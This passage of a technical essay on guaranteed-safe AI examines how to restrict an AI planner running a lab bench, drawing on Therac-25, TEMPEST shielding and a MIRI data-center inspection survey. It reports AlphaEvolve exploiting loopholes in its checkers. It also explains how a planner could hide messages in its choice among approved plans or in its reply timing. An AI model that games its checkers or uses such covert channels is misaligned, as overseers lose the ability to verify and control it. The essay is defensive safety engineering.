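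The calculation depends on the assumption that harmful plans score higher. If the score were unrelated to the effect, the risk would stay at 10⁻⁴ however long the search ran. If harmful plans scored worse, searching would make the bench safer. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, but there are reasons to expect harmful plans to score higher. Moving faster or using more force often saves modeled time but also tends to take a machine outside the conditions in which engineers measured it. Wang and colleagues note that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

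*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then chooses a rarely visited shortcut as the best route. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data did not include the forklifts that use it. Delgrange argues more broadly that current estimates of how far a model departs from reality often assume a fixed data distribution, whereas the robot goes to different places as its policy improves.

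A search can also exploit gaps in the checker, as has happened in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions by evolving programs to improve a score. Some of its checkers tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, a function that must be positive everywhere can pass such a test and still be negative between the points. AlphaEvolve found and exploited loopholes of this kind, so the paper calls for robust evaluation environments. It does not report how often this happened.

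A restriction changes the one-in-10,000 figure itself. If the motor cannot shake the frame, a planner can search a billion plans without finding one that does. The remaining risk is that the motor is stronger than the laboratory believes.

### Where the failure rates can come from

A laboratory therefore cannot simply take its pᵢ from records of ordinary operation. If a lid has come loose once in 10,000 runs planned by technicians, that rate applies to technicians' plans. A planner that prefers fast reversals might loosen the lid every week. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars. A million miles without an intervention suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only in the same conditions, and human drivers may start to behave more aggressively around the cars once they are used to them. Even in the same conditions the inference is weak,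 because a car that failed once per million miles on average would have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure.

To be 95% confident that a restriction fails less often than once in 10,000 runs, the laboratory needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Five restrictions tested separately need 150,000. Those runs also have to include the commands that are hardest on the restriction. One way to find these is to reward a planner on a physical test bench for shaking a lid loose. If it succeeds, the laboratory knows that the lid can be shaken loose, but if it fails, the result covers only the plans it tried, and a stronger planner might succeed.

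A restriction's reliability is easier to quantify when its failure does not depend on the plan. A motor's maximum torque depends mainly on its construction and power supply, so an engineer can calculate the worst case and then check it by running the motor at full power. The most likely remaining failures are that someone fitted the wrong motor or turned up the supply, and an inspection before the run can catch both. An engineer cannot calculate a similar worst case for a lid held on by friction, because its grip depends on wear, how firmly the last person pressed it down, and every movement the arm has made since.

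## Limiting what the actuators can do

Actuators are a good place to start restricting a site because their physical limits apply to every plan. If a motor is too weak to shake the frame, for example, no plan can use it to shake the bench. The laboratory first lists everything each actuator does to its surroundings. It then restricts the planner to a small set of commands with limits, enforces those limits in hardware that the planner cannot change, and looks for commands that are harmless alone but harmful in combination.

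### Everything a motor does

A model of the bench will include what each actuator is for. The trouble usually comes from its other effects.

| Actuator | Intended effect | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Arm motor | Moves the dispensing tip from well to well | Shakes the frame, gives off heat and radio noise, lowers the mains voltage when it starts, can hit a vial or a hand |
| Pump | Moves liquid from a vessel into a well | Makes the tubing jump, warms the liquid, draws current, leaves a drip on the tip, sprays when the reservoir runs dry |

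Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, and checking the hardware device by device is a practical way to find effects the model is missing. The laboratory can then model each missing effect, limit it, or show that it is too small to break either rule about the wells.

Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete, but a limit on energy covers some of what it misses. Suppose the arm's power supply can deliver at most 20 watts. In a minute, the motor can put out no more than 1,200 joules, counting heat, motion, sound and radio waves together. If all of that went into the roughly 19 milliliters of liquid in a full 96-well plate, the liquid would warm by about 15 degrees. On a real bench most of the heat would go elsewhere, but a 20-watt limit cannot by itself rule out a breach of the temperature rule. A 1-watt supply could warm the liquid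 by less than one degree in the same time.

The energy argument leaves out energy already stored at the site, in a raised weight, a charged capacitor or a pair of reactive chemicals. Limiting energy also does little to prevent interference, because radio noise carrying a tiny fraction of a watt can upset a sensitive balance.

### A short list of commands

If the planner can set the motor's voltage a thousand times a second, with 256 levels to choose from, one second of motion allows 256¹⁰⁰⁰ different command streams. Nobody can test a useful fraction of them. The laboratory could instead accept only typed commands, which have a fixed name and a fixed set of arguments, each with its own permitted values. A simple trusted controller would turn each valid command into motor currents and discard anything else. Three commands might be enough for the bench: move to one of 96 wells at one of two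 speeds, dispense between 5 and 50 microliters in steps of 5, and wait.

There are now 18,240 possible moves from one well to another. The laboratory can run them all in about 25 hours, at five seconds each, with an accelerometer on the frame. The test would not cover a bench loaded differently later, so the laboratory should repeat it with full vials and with empty ones.

A range limit keeps the arm away from the vials. A speed limit makes collisions gentler, since halving the speed cuts the impact energy to a quarter. An acceleration limit keeps the arm from snapping back, which a speed limit alone doesn't prevent. An arm that moves at only 0.2 meters per second and reverses within a hundredth of a second accelerates at about 4 g. Spreading the reversal over half a second cuts the acceleration by a factor of 50.

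Computer security has a similar rule, the principle of least privilege, under which every program gets only the access its job requires. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that designers routinely ignore it and that some AI systems have almost unrestricted access to the world. Narrow commands do, however, prevent the bench from doing some useful tasks.

### Software limits, interlocks and mechanical stops

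A limit is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. The laboratory could write the limit into the controller's software, install an interlock that blocks an action unless a physical condition holds, or add a physical barrier.

| Kind of limit | Example on the bench | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Software limit | The controller rejects any move that is too fast | The code is right for every sequence of inputs, the processor runs it as written, and the planner cannot change it |
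| Interlock | A relay cuts the pump for reagent B when the plate's thermometer reads above 14 degrees | The sensor reads correctly even in unexpected conditions, the relay acts in time and opens if it loses power, and nobody has bypassed it |
| Mechanical stop | A steel post keeps the arm away from the vials | The post is in the right place and can withstand the motor's hardest push |

The mechanical stop relies on the fewest assumptions, but it is crude. A post cannot block the arm when the plate is warm and let it through when the plate is cold. An interlock, such as a gate switch that stops a robot when someone opens its fence, can respond to one or two measured conditions. Software can apply almost any rule, so designers are tempted to use it for the whole job, even though it relies on the most assumptions.

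If the controller's software reads a thermometer and decides whether to open a relay, the limit is in software, even if the drawing labels it an interlock. Some limits need no sensor. An ordinary direct-current motor produces force in proportion to its current, so a circuit that caps the current also caps the force. If a soldered resistor sets the cap, someone has to physically replace the resistor to change it.

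### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed eleven in the US and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

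The machine produced a beam of electrons. For shallow tissue, magnets spread the beam, which then went straight to the patient. For deeper tissue, the beam struck a target to make X-rays, which then passed through a filter that evened them out. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current that electron treatment did, according to *Medical Devices*, a later account based on the same investigation. A turntable moved either the magnets or the target and filter into the beam's path. The main hazard was running the beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position.

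AECL's earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, grew out of machines that hospitals had used without a computer, and they kept the hardware safety features. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the electron beam's scanning, and mechanical interlocks guarded the rest of the machine. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25 and moved many of the checks to software. Three microswitches still sensed the turntable's position, but the computer was responsible for checking it. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy, without justifying the figure.

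In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and pressed return past the other entries. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made in that time. One routine moved the turntable to the position for electrons after another had set the beam for X-rays, and the software did not check that the two matched. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months later. Within three weeks of his treatment, a second patient received a fatal overdose after the same sequence of keys was entered.

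The machine had a shutoff for high readings, but it tripped only after three in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The console then showed that the first patient had received 6 units out of 202, probably because the beam had saturated the chambers that measure the dose. An interlock that stopped the beam when the measured total reached the prescription would not have tripped.

The Therac-20 had the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that whenever a new class of students used one, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. He found that the students were setting off the bug by editing the entries in unusual ways. Leveson and Turner explain that the bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because its protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

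Accident records rarely allow such a close comparison of the same faulty software with and without independent hardware. But the machines differed in other ways, and one bug cannot show how often such circuits would save a patient. In Chicago, fuses had been blowing ever since the center got the machine, and nobody had recognized this as evidence of a dangerous software error. A laboratory that fits interlocks should therefore record every trip and find out which commands caused it.

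Another accident involved a software check that sometimes didn't run. In January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, the turntable was in the position for lining up the patient, where there should be no beam. During setup, a routine added one to a counter on every pass, and the software checked the position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed the set button at that moment. The patient was supposed to receive 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. The console showed no dose, and the turntable had no measuring chamber in that position because the designers had not expected a beam there.

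AECL's early repairs show how hard it is to close a pathway that nobody has identified correctly. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a microswitch, modified the switches and told users that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient at Yakima developed burns that December, the staff did not suspect an overdose, partly because of that figure. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the 1987 accident at Yakima. After the Tyler accidents, AECL told clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. This prevented the Tyler sequence but left the counter unchanged.

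The final plan of July 1987 was closer to the method described here. It disabled all but three editing keys. It also added a circuit, independent of the software, that stops the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold, and interlocks that prevent a beam when the turntable is in the wrong position. A consultant who inspected the code for scanning and energy selection found no faulty path but could not be very confident, because the code was complex and time was short. AECL therefore fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer for both functions. Leveson and Turner quote an FDA official who could not be certain that every dose-related software error was gone but was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophe. That was reasonable, because the single-pulse circuit works whether or not anyone has found the errors.

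Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that designers still often replace hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. She adds that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not from code that fails to meet them. A proof that the code meets its requirements would not prevent those accidents, but in a radiation therapy machine, a hardware interlock that responds to the beam itself could still prevent some of them.

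### Harmless commands that combine

The Tyler operator pressed only permitted keys. The overdose required a particular sequence typed at a particular speed, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, had to practice before he could type fast enough to reproduce it.

A verifier can catch a bad sequence of moves if the model includes the quantity that builds up, such as the volume of liquid in a well. It can miss a sequence that makes the bench's frame sway if the model leaves out the sway. Suppose the frame naturally sways five times a second and the arm moves gently back and forth at the same rate. Each push adds to the sway, though no single move would look dangerous on the accelerometer. If the frame's damping is 2% of the minimum needed to prevent oscillation, the sway can grow to 25 times the displacement that the same force would cause if applied steadily.

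Testing every sequence is not feasible, because the 18,240 moves form about 3.5 million consecutive pairs, which would take more than a year to run, and there are far more longer sequences. Limiting the rate of commands keeps this kind of build-up small. If the controller has to wait five seconds between moves, only about 4% of the sway from one move is left when the next begins. As long as the frame behaves like a simple spring, no sequence can then shake it more than about 5% harder than the worst single move, so the 25-hour test of single moves covers whole plans once a small margin is added.

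A pause between moves doesn't undo every effect of the earlier ones. A motor may take an hour to cool, and a bolt that has worked loose stays loose. The laboratory has to model these lasting effects or limit the number of moves between inspections. Even a slight effect can matter, as with the evolved oscillators at Sussex that ran only if the board's switches closed in the original order.

### Devices that act only on a proof

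Tegmark and Omohundro propose to put the verifier's check inside the actuator. They define a provable contract as secure hardware that checks whether an action meets a formal specification before the action happens. Provably compliant hardware is a device that operates under such a contract, such as a lock that opens only for the right key or a plane that cannot fly into a building. Anyone who wants the device to act, whether a person or an AI system, has to supply a proof that the action is safe. Checking a proof takes little computation, even when finding it requires an enormous search. They cite a checker for MetaMath, a formal system for mathematics, that is only 300 lines of Python. Because the device checks the proof itself, the proof's author and their intentions don't matter.

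The check is useless if someone can open the case and wire around it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, electromagnetic fields, acceleration and pressure, and a chip that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. A device might also destroy dangerous materials inside it. They admit that an attacker could trigger these defenses to disable the device. They also list the theory of provably compliant hardware as an open problem, including how to bound the difference between a device and its mathematical description, so making violations "provably physically impossible" is still a goal.

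One of their examples is a DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA to order, which "would not operate without a proof of safety". The easiest version to build would block every sequence on a list. Software that does this is simple enough to verify, but the list may not include every dangerous sequence. Someone could design a new one, or order several harmless fragments and join them afterwards, which is the problem of combined commands again.

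Dickson's essay on the limits of formal verification argues that no one should expect provably safe DNA synthesizers because, as *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports his argument, predicting a virus's virulence would take a molecular simulation of an entire body. The paper replies that a guarantee needs much less than a prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one can model whether any of its proteins could let it in by interacting with any protein on the surface of human cells. Each model needs only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometers in radius. Ten viral proteins and a few thousand surface proteins would require tens of thousands of small simulations, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body.

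If each pair is modeled soundly, this rule is a sound overapproximation, and it blocks some harmless sequences along with the harmful ones. The reply accepts that the rule would exclude some helpful gene therapies, which often use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. It suggests permitting a flagged sequence if researchers have an antibody that neutralizes it and blocking it if no antibody works, but concedes that this is too hard for current capabilities.

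The reply refutes the claim that a guarantee needs a simulated body, but its rule covers only one kind of harm. The rule would allow a bacterial toxin that punctures cells from the outside, or a virus that kills wheat. The designer of a synthesizer has to think of each kind of harm and write a rule for it. A radiation machine or a robotic arm is much easier to restrict, because a limit on dose or force covers most of the danger.

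### Messages hidden in approved answers

Even if every limit holds and the verifier approves only safe plans, the planner still chooses which safe plan to submit. That choice can carry a hidden message, a technique called steganography. If a plan must fill 24 wells and the specification allows any order, there are about 6 × 10²³ possible orders. The choice of order can therefore carry 79 bits, enough to spell a phrase of about 16 letters. A technician, another AI system or a later run of the same planner could read the phrase in the bench's log. Limits on speed and force don't prevent this, because every order complies with them.

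*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the verifier should require a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The planner can then only give that solution or decline, and a choice between two options conveys at most one bit.

The one-bit limit covers the content of a single answer, but a designer also has to close other channels. A thousand one-bit answers can convey a thousand bits. If the planner can choose in which second of a minute to reply, the timing adds almost six bits per answer. Releasing every answer at a fixed time removes this channel. Most theorems have many proofs, so the planner's choice of proof can also carry information, and the verifier should delete the proof after checking it. The limit applies only to what the planner chooses, so it doesn't stop the frame from shaking if the only correct plan shakes it.

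Unique solutions are also rare outside mathematics. The largest prime below a million is unique, but almost any plan for the lab bench has a huge number of variants that work equally well. Ten optional pauses with ten possible lengths each give ten billion variants, or about 33 bits, even if the order of the wells is fixed. Most programs and engineering designs also have many equally good variants.

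The laboratory could add rules that leave only one acceptable plan, such as filling the wells in numerical order, using a single speed and allowing no optional pauses. But proving that no other plan satisfies the rules is usually harder than checking one plan, and the rules would already determine much of the plan. The reply's weaker option is to put an upper bound on the entropy of the choice, meaning the amount of information it can carry. If seven plans are acceptable, the planner has eight options including declining, so it can convey at most three bits. Sometimes it is easier to have a trusted program rewrite the planner's answer in a standard form, for example by sorting the wells into numerical order, and have the verifier check the result again. This removes the 79 bits without any proof of uniqueness.

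Narrowing the choice also limits the damage that a search can do by accident. In the earlier example, one acceptable plan in 10,000 shakes the frame. If the planner can choose among only 32 plans (five bits), the chance that any of them shakes the frame is about 0.3%. This holds only if the method of picking the 32 doesn't favor plans that shake the frame. A rule that accepts only the fastest plan might leave a single solution and pass the uniqueness test, but the fastest plan is the one most likely to snap the arm back.

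## Shielding against electromagnetic and other physical leakage

Restricting a machine's commands does not prevent unwanted emissions while it carries out approved ones. The bench's motors, for example, hum and emit radio noise under every plan. Metal walls, filters and physical gaps can contain much of this, but most engineering knowledge about building them comes from governments protecting secrets, and a laboratory that wants a valid proof can use only part of it unchanged.

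### Why equipment emits and picks up signals

A changing current creates changing electric and magnetic fields around its wire. Some of the energy leaves as radio waves, and some drives small currents in nearby metal. Digital equipment switches currents millions or billions of times a second, so each of its wires is a weak transmitter. Each wire is also a weak receiver, because incoming fields drive currents in it. This is how the copper tracks on the Sussex test board served as an aerial.

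Signals also travel along shared metal. If a motor draws ten amps through a stretch of power line with a resistance of a tenth of an ohm, every other device at that end of the line receives one volt less. A water pipe or an air duct can pick up a signal in one room and carry it to the next.

The US National Security Agency writes the technical rules on electromagnetic leaks for American government sites. According to its *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), a system can leak even when each device in it passes its emission test, because leakage also depends on the length, route and grounding of its cables. A metal braid around a cable blocks radio waves well if installers bond it all the way round at the ends. If they connect it with a long, thin ground wire instead, the wire can act as an aerial.

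### How TEMPEST began

TEMPEST is NSA's code name for the study and control of unintended emissions that could reveal secrets. *TEMPEST*, a secret 1972 NSA article released in part in 2007, traces the subject to an accidental discovery during the Second World War. While Bell Laboratories was testing a machine that enciphered teletype messages for the US military, a researcher noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab each time the machine stepped. He found he could read the message from the spikes.

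The military used the machine with one-time tapes, which combine each character of a message with a random character used only once. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no amount of computing power can break such a cipher from the encrypted text alone. His proof doesn't cover the other signals that the oscilloscope was picking up.

The Army's Signal Corps doubted that the effect mattered outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers moved into a building about 80 feet from the Corps's code room in New York, recorded signals for an hour, and within four hours had recovered about 75% of the text. They suggested shielding for signals that travel through space, filtering for those on power and signal lines, and masking, which hides a signal among others. But containing the signals meant enclosing the machine almost completely, which trapped heat, made maintenance very difficult and left operators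 with poor access to the controls. The Signal Corps rejected the enclosed version and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each communications center.

In 1951 the CIA found the problem again in the same machine and read text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters worked fairly well against leakage through the wires. For the radio emissions, a new rule required intelligence stations to control the ground for 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletype machines at once, or get a waiver. NSA admits that the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary"; officials thought it was the largest zone most stations could maintain. The agency also tested its other cipher machines and found that all of them radiated.

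### Decibels, distance and emission levels

Engineers express signal loss in decibels (dB). A loss of 10 dB divides a signal's power by 10, 20 dB divides it by 100, and 100 dB divides it by ten billion. Successive losses add, so 40 dB from a wall and 30 dB from distance make 70 dB, unless the signal has a way around the wall.

Radio power in open space falls with the square of the distance, so a site can accept equipment that leaks more if it keeps eavesdroppers farther away. NSA's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992) defines three levels of equipment on this basis. NATO has three matching levels, and EE World's *What are the three levels of TEMPEST testing?* relates both sets to how close an eavesdropper can get.

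| NSA level | NATO level | Nearest eavesdropper | Loss in open space, compared with 1 meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A | About 1 meter, or the next room | 0 dB |
| II | B | 20 meters | 26 dB |
| III | C | 100 meters | 40 dB |

The figures in the last column come from ordinary arithmetic because the actual emission limits are classified. Testers measure one meter from the machine, but NSA warns that a machine that passes may still emit signals that are usable farther away. NSA considers Levels II and III adequate only in a suitably protected place.

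A site also has to keep secrets from leaving on ordinary wires. NSA calls equipment that handles unencrypted secrets RED and everything else BLACK. The recommended gap between them depends on the "inspectable space", the area where eavesdropping is impractical or where the authorities can legally find and remove a device. If that space extends less than 20 meters, NSA recommends at least 50 centimeters between Level I RED equipment and any BLACK equipment, power line or metal pipe that leaves the area, and a meter for noisier machines. If it extends more than 100 meters, the gaps apply mainly to wires that leave the area or connect to a radio transmitter.

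RED and BLACK wires should run at least 5 centimeters apart, or 15 if they run side by side for more than 30 meters. American defense inspectors still check for this. Poor separation could make classified information detectable outside, according to the December 2025 checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST* (2025). A site with proper separation can still have emission faults, so the U.S. Department of Defense's installation handbook, *MIL-HDBK-232A*, treats separation and emission control as distinct.

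### Shielded enclosures and their openings

When a system is too large or complicated to fix device by device, NSA allows a site to shield the whole facility, but only after a thorough comparison of costs. *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found TEMPEST countermeasures very expensive and called for better evaluations of which ones a site needs.

NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (NSA 94-106, 1994) requires the isolation on a shielded room's power supply to attenuate signals by at least 100 dB at every frequency from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. MIRI cites tests in which some enclosures designed to the specification attenuated radio signals by about 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz.

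Solid metal can weaken a signal by far more than 100 dB. MIRI calculates that an 800 MHz radio wave loses about 9 dB for every 7 micrometers of mild steel, so a sheet 1 millimeter thick would in theory weaken it by more than 1,200 dB. The 100 dB figure is lower because the signal escapes through openings such as seams, vents, cables and the edge of the door.

Cheaper construction provides much less shielding. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in the trade magazine *In Compliance* about rooms for intelligence work, examines a foil that the usual construction rules for such rooms identify as a radio barrier. According to the manufacturer's data, the foil cannot provide 100 dB of shielding above 1.5 GHz. The sequel, *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2*, describes a facility that meets NSA 94-106, which requires shielding on all six sides.

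Air has to get in and out of the enclosure, and it can do so through metal tubes, which carry radio waves only above a cutoff frequency that depends on their width. For a round tube 1 centimeter across, the cutoff is about 17.6 GHz, and waves far below it lose about 32 dB per centimeter of length. At 10 GHz, a tube 4 centimeters long weakens the waves by a little over 100 dB. A vent can combine many such tubes, though the total leak grows with their number.

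A wire inside a metal tube carries radio waves of any frequency, so running one through the tube defeats its shielding. Glass fiber does not conduct, so NSA favors sending data across the wall as light. Isolators that work this way can provide more than 120 dB of isolation. The fiber cable must not contain the steel strands that some cables include for strength.

Electric power usually enters on copper wires. A power filter blocks high frequencies but must let through the mains frequency and any other slowly changing signal. The NSA does not consider power-line filters a guaranteed remedy, and it prefers a filter designed for each device to one large set for the building.

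A shielded enclosure leaks when its door is open. If an open door gives no protection and stands open 1% of the time, the average leak is at least that of a 20 dB enclosure, however good the walls are. An interlock can cut power to the bench when the door opens, but the laboratory then loses a run whenever somebody needs to go in.

### What remains classified

Outsiders can read how NSA tests a machine's emissions, but not how much the machine may emit. Before releasing its 1992 test requirements, NSA removed about half of them, including the tables of limits. A 1998 freedom-of-information request covered 22 TEMPEST documents, and the agency released parts of two. On appeal, it released three in full and five in part, including the 1994 and 1995 documents. In the 1972 history, the sections on seismic signals, "flooding" and "anomalies" are still blank except for fragments.

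Interest in such leakage has revived recently. In a letter, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Brown (2026) asked GAO to investigate whether the government and makers of consumer electronics have adequate defenses. According to Wyden's office, in *Wyden, Brown Call on Federal Watchdog to Investigate Risks*, they attached a Congressional Research Service memo, which notes that much about the subject remains classified.

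Because the Level I limit is secret, a laboratory could buy Level I equipment but couldn't write "emissions stay below the Level I limit" into a proof. It has to set its own limit and measure emissions against it.

### From decibels to bits

A signal far weaker than the noise around it can still carry information. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which any transmitter and receiver can reliably send data through a noisy channel:

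C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S and N are the powers of the signal and the noise at the receiver. A telephone line with a band of 3,000 Hz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry at most about 30,000 bits per second. The formula assumes steady random noise that the receiver cannot predict and subtract.

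MIRI's technical governance team used the formula in its May 2026 survey, based on a three-week study. The team considered a data center covered by an AI treaty, where inspectors tap the fiber links to check what the chips are doing. The owner, who may be a state, tries to get around the taps. The team treats a leak of a few kilobits per second as tolerable, because copying a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years.

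To hold a 1 GHz band to 1 kilobit per second, log₂(1 + S/N) can be at most one millionth, so S/N can be at most 2^0.000001 − 1, or about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷. The signal must be at least about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or about 62 dB below it.

Whether the 100 dB enclosure is enough depends on the strength of the source. The 62 dB figure compares a signal with noise, while the 100 dB figure compares the signal inside the wall with the same signal outside, so the 38 dB difference between them is not a safety margin. At room temperature, the unavoidable thermal noise in a 1 GHz band is about 4 × 10⁻¹² watts. A source of one milliwatt behind a 100 dB wall leaks 10⁻¹³ watts, only 16 dB below the noise, and the formula then allows about 36 million bits per second. This is a worst case, since no real receiver catches all of the leaked power, but the laboratory or the inspectors would still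 need another 46 dB to reach 62 dB.

MIRI proposes combining several measures to provide the remaining protection. Groups of eight racks would sit in sheet-metal enclosures, with cables, air and water passing through ducts that have at least two right-angle bends. MIRI prefers these enclosures to rooms built to NSA 94-106 because racks need so much air, power and fiber that meeting the full specification would be complicated. Filters on the power lines would reduce leakage, and a noise source inside the enclosure would mask what remains. The metal would keep the noise from interfering with anything outside. Sensors would monitor for unexpected signals. Because the inspectors control the noise, they could switch it off for an instant or subtract it from the sensor recordings.

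One measure is seldom enough to prevent leakage. On power lines, for example, commercial filters built to TEMPEST standards typically let through a band several kilohertz wide. If that band is 10 kHz and a signal in it is as strong as the noise, the Shannon–Hartley formula gives 10 kilobits per second for each cable. Each group of racks is served by 64 cables, so it could leak 640 kilobits per second. MIRI estimates that adding noise to each line and subtracting it at the sensor would reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable.

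The final measure is inspection. If a fraction p of the devices hide something and inspectors take apart n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming each teardown reveals anything hidden. With ten teardowns, the chance is about 65% if the owner has altered a tenth of the racks, but only about 10% if the owner has altered a hundredth.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the racks. Guards and inspections are extra, and taking apart ten racks would destroy or disassemble tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment each time. The survey calls the estimate a work in progress, mainly because manufacturers make the power filters largely to order and nobody could give a price for large volumes. It also recommends that treaty members build a prototype and attack it before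 relying on the design. The figures are rough, but they suggest that the idea isn't absurdly expensive.

### What changes when the aim is a valid proof

The inspectors want to stop information from getting out. A U.S. Air Force instruction likewise describes emission security as mostly a matter of confidentiality. The proof about the bench instead depends on the bench and its surroundings not changing each other in ways the model leaves out.

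Signals coming in matter as much as signals going out. Suppose a radio on a technician's belt induces a small voltage in the thermometer's cable, and the interlock reads 13 degrees when the plate is at 16. The pump for reagent B then runs when it should not. A plain metal wall weakens signals by the same amount in both directions, so an enclosure built to keep secrets in also protects the thermometer. Other TEMPEST measures work only one way. For example, NSA suggests connecting a television cable that enters a secure room through a video recorder, which lets the program in and keeps secrets from getting out along the cable, but the cable could still bring in interference.

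Running ten teletype machines at once protects a message, and a noise source protects a data center, but masking leaks with noise can also disturb a laboratory balance. The laboratory would have to include the noise in its model or use thicker metal and better seals instead.

Sound shows how preventing information leaks differs from preventing physical influence. NSA found that lining a room with ordinary acoustic tile made it easier to extract secrets from a recording of the machines inside, because the tile absorbed echoes that had blurred the sound. If the laboratory is instead worried that the noise will shake something, the tile can only help.

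How much leakage is tolerable also depends on what a few bits can do. MIRI's allowance of 1 kilobit per second would carry the text of a 75,000-word book in an hour. That is of little use to someone trying to copy an AI model, but one bit is enough to open a remote-controlled valve. Limiting the same 1 GHz band to one bit per day would require a signal 141 dB below the noise, which is 79 dB lower than MIRI's target and far beyond what the laboratory could demonstrate by measurement.

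The laboratory may not need as much shielding as NSA requires. NSA has to assume that an enemy will use the best receiver available, whereas the laboratory can decide what equipment stands near the bench. A hand-cranked valve with no radio cannot respond to a signal of any strength. If a device must be there, such as the balance, the laboratory can measure how strong a field it tolerates. If the balance reads correctly in fields up to 1 volt per meter and the motors produce 10, it needs 20 dB of shielding, which cuts the field by a factor of ten, plus a margin. A simple metal box might be enough. The proof then assumes that the field at the balance stays below 1 volt per meter, which the laboratory can check with a field meter.

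This easier standard holds only if nobody is listening. If the planner could have a partner outside, such as another AI system with a good receiver or a person who wants its messages, the laboratory must again protect secrets. It would also lack an advantage that MIRI counts on: the data center's owner loses everything if inspectors catch it cheating once. The threat of a random inspection can deter a government, but it doesn't prevent an accidental splash or a voltage dip.

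### Sound, vibration, heat, water and power

Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, lists magnetic, acoustic, seismic and optical leaks alongside radio and conducted signals. MIRI adds sound and electrical signals carried by cooling water, and claims that its list is complete. Each carrier has a standard barrier, but none of these barriers blocks all leakage.

| Carrier | Barrier | What still gets through |
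|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | Continuous metal, vents made of narrow tubes | Slow magnetic fields |
| Sound in air | Metal panels, ducts with right-angle bends | Low hum |
| Vibration in solids | Air gaps, soft mounts | Slow swaying |
| Cooling water | A break where the water falls through air | Changes in flow and temperature |
| Power line | Filters, or a supply that regenerates the current | Changes in the load |
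| Heat | Insulation, separate cooling | Slow drift |

Most of the leakage that remains after shielding is slow. That nearly solves the problem for MIRI, which sets aside magnetic and thermal leaks because slow signals carry few bits. A laboratory cannot set them aside, because slow effects often have the largest physical impact. Its concerns include a frame that sways five times a second and a well that warms past 15 degrees.

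MIRI puts the loss of ultrasound through a single metal panel at about 88 dB, with another 15 to 25 dB at each right-angle turn in a duct. At 100 Hz, by the usual rule for thin panels, a 1-millimeter steel sheet blocks only about 11 dB. Vibration mounts are also weak at low frequencies, because a mount passes on nearly all vibration slower than its own natural frequency. Soft mounts with a natural frequency of 1 Hz would pass on about 4% of the bench's 5 Hz sway, while stiff rubber feet with a natural frequency of 10 Hz would slightly amplify it.

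MIRI's break in the cooling line is a tank in which the water falls through air, so there is no continuous column of water to carry sound or current. A transparent tank also lets inspectors see any hidden cable. For metal pipes and air ducts, NSA recommends a non-conductive section where they leave the controlled area, but it puts life safety and building codes first. Codes may prohibit some materials in sprinkler systems, for example, so the laboratory may have to move its equipment away from the pipe instead.

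The laboratory can go further than filtering its power line. An uninterruptible power supply converts the mains to direct current and then generates new alternating current from it, which the NSA says should, in theory, isolate the line well. But the supply still draws more from the mains when the load rises, so a starting motor could trip the breaker that feeds the freezer. A battery could avoid this by powering the whole run with the plug pulled out. A bench that uses 200 watts for two hours would need 400 watt-hours. The laboratory would recharge the battery between runs, at a steady rate that doesn't depend on the plan.

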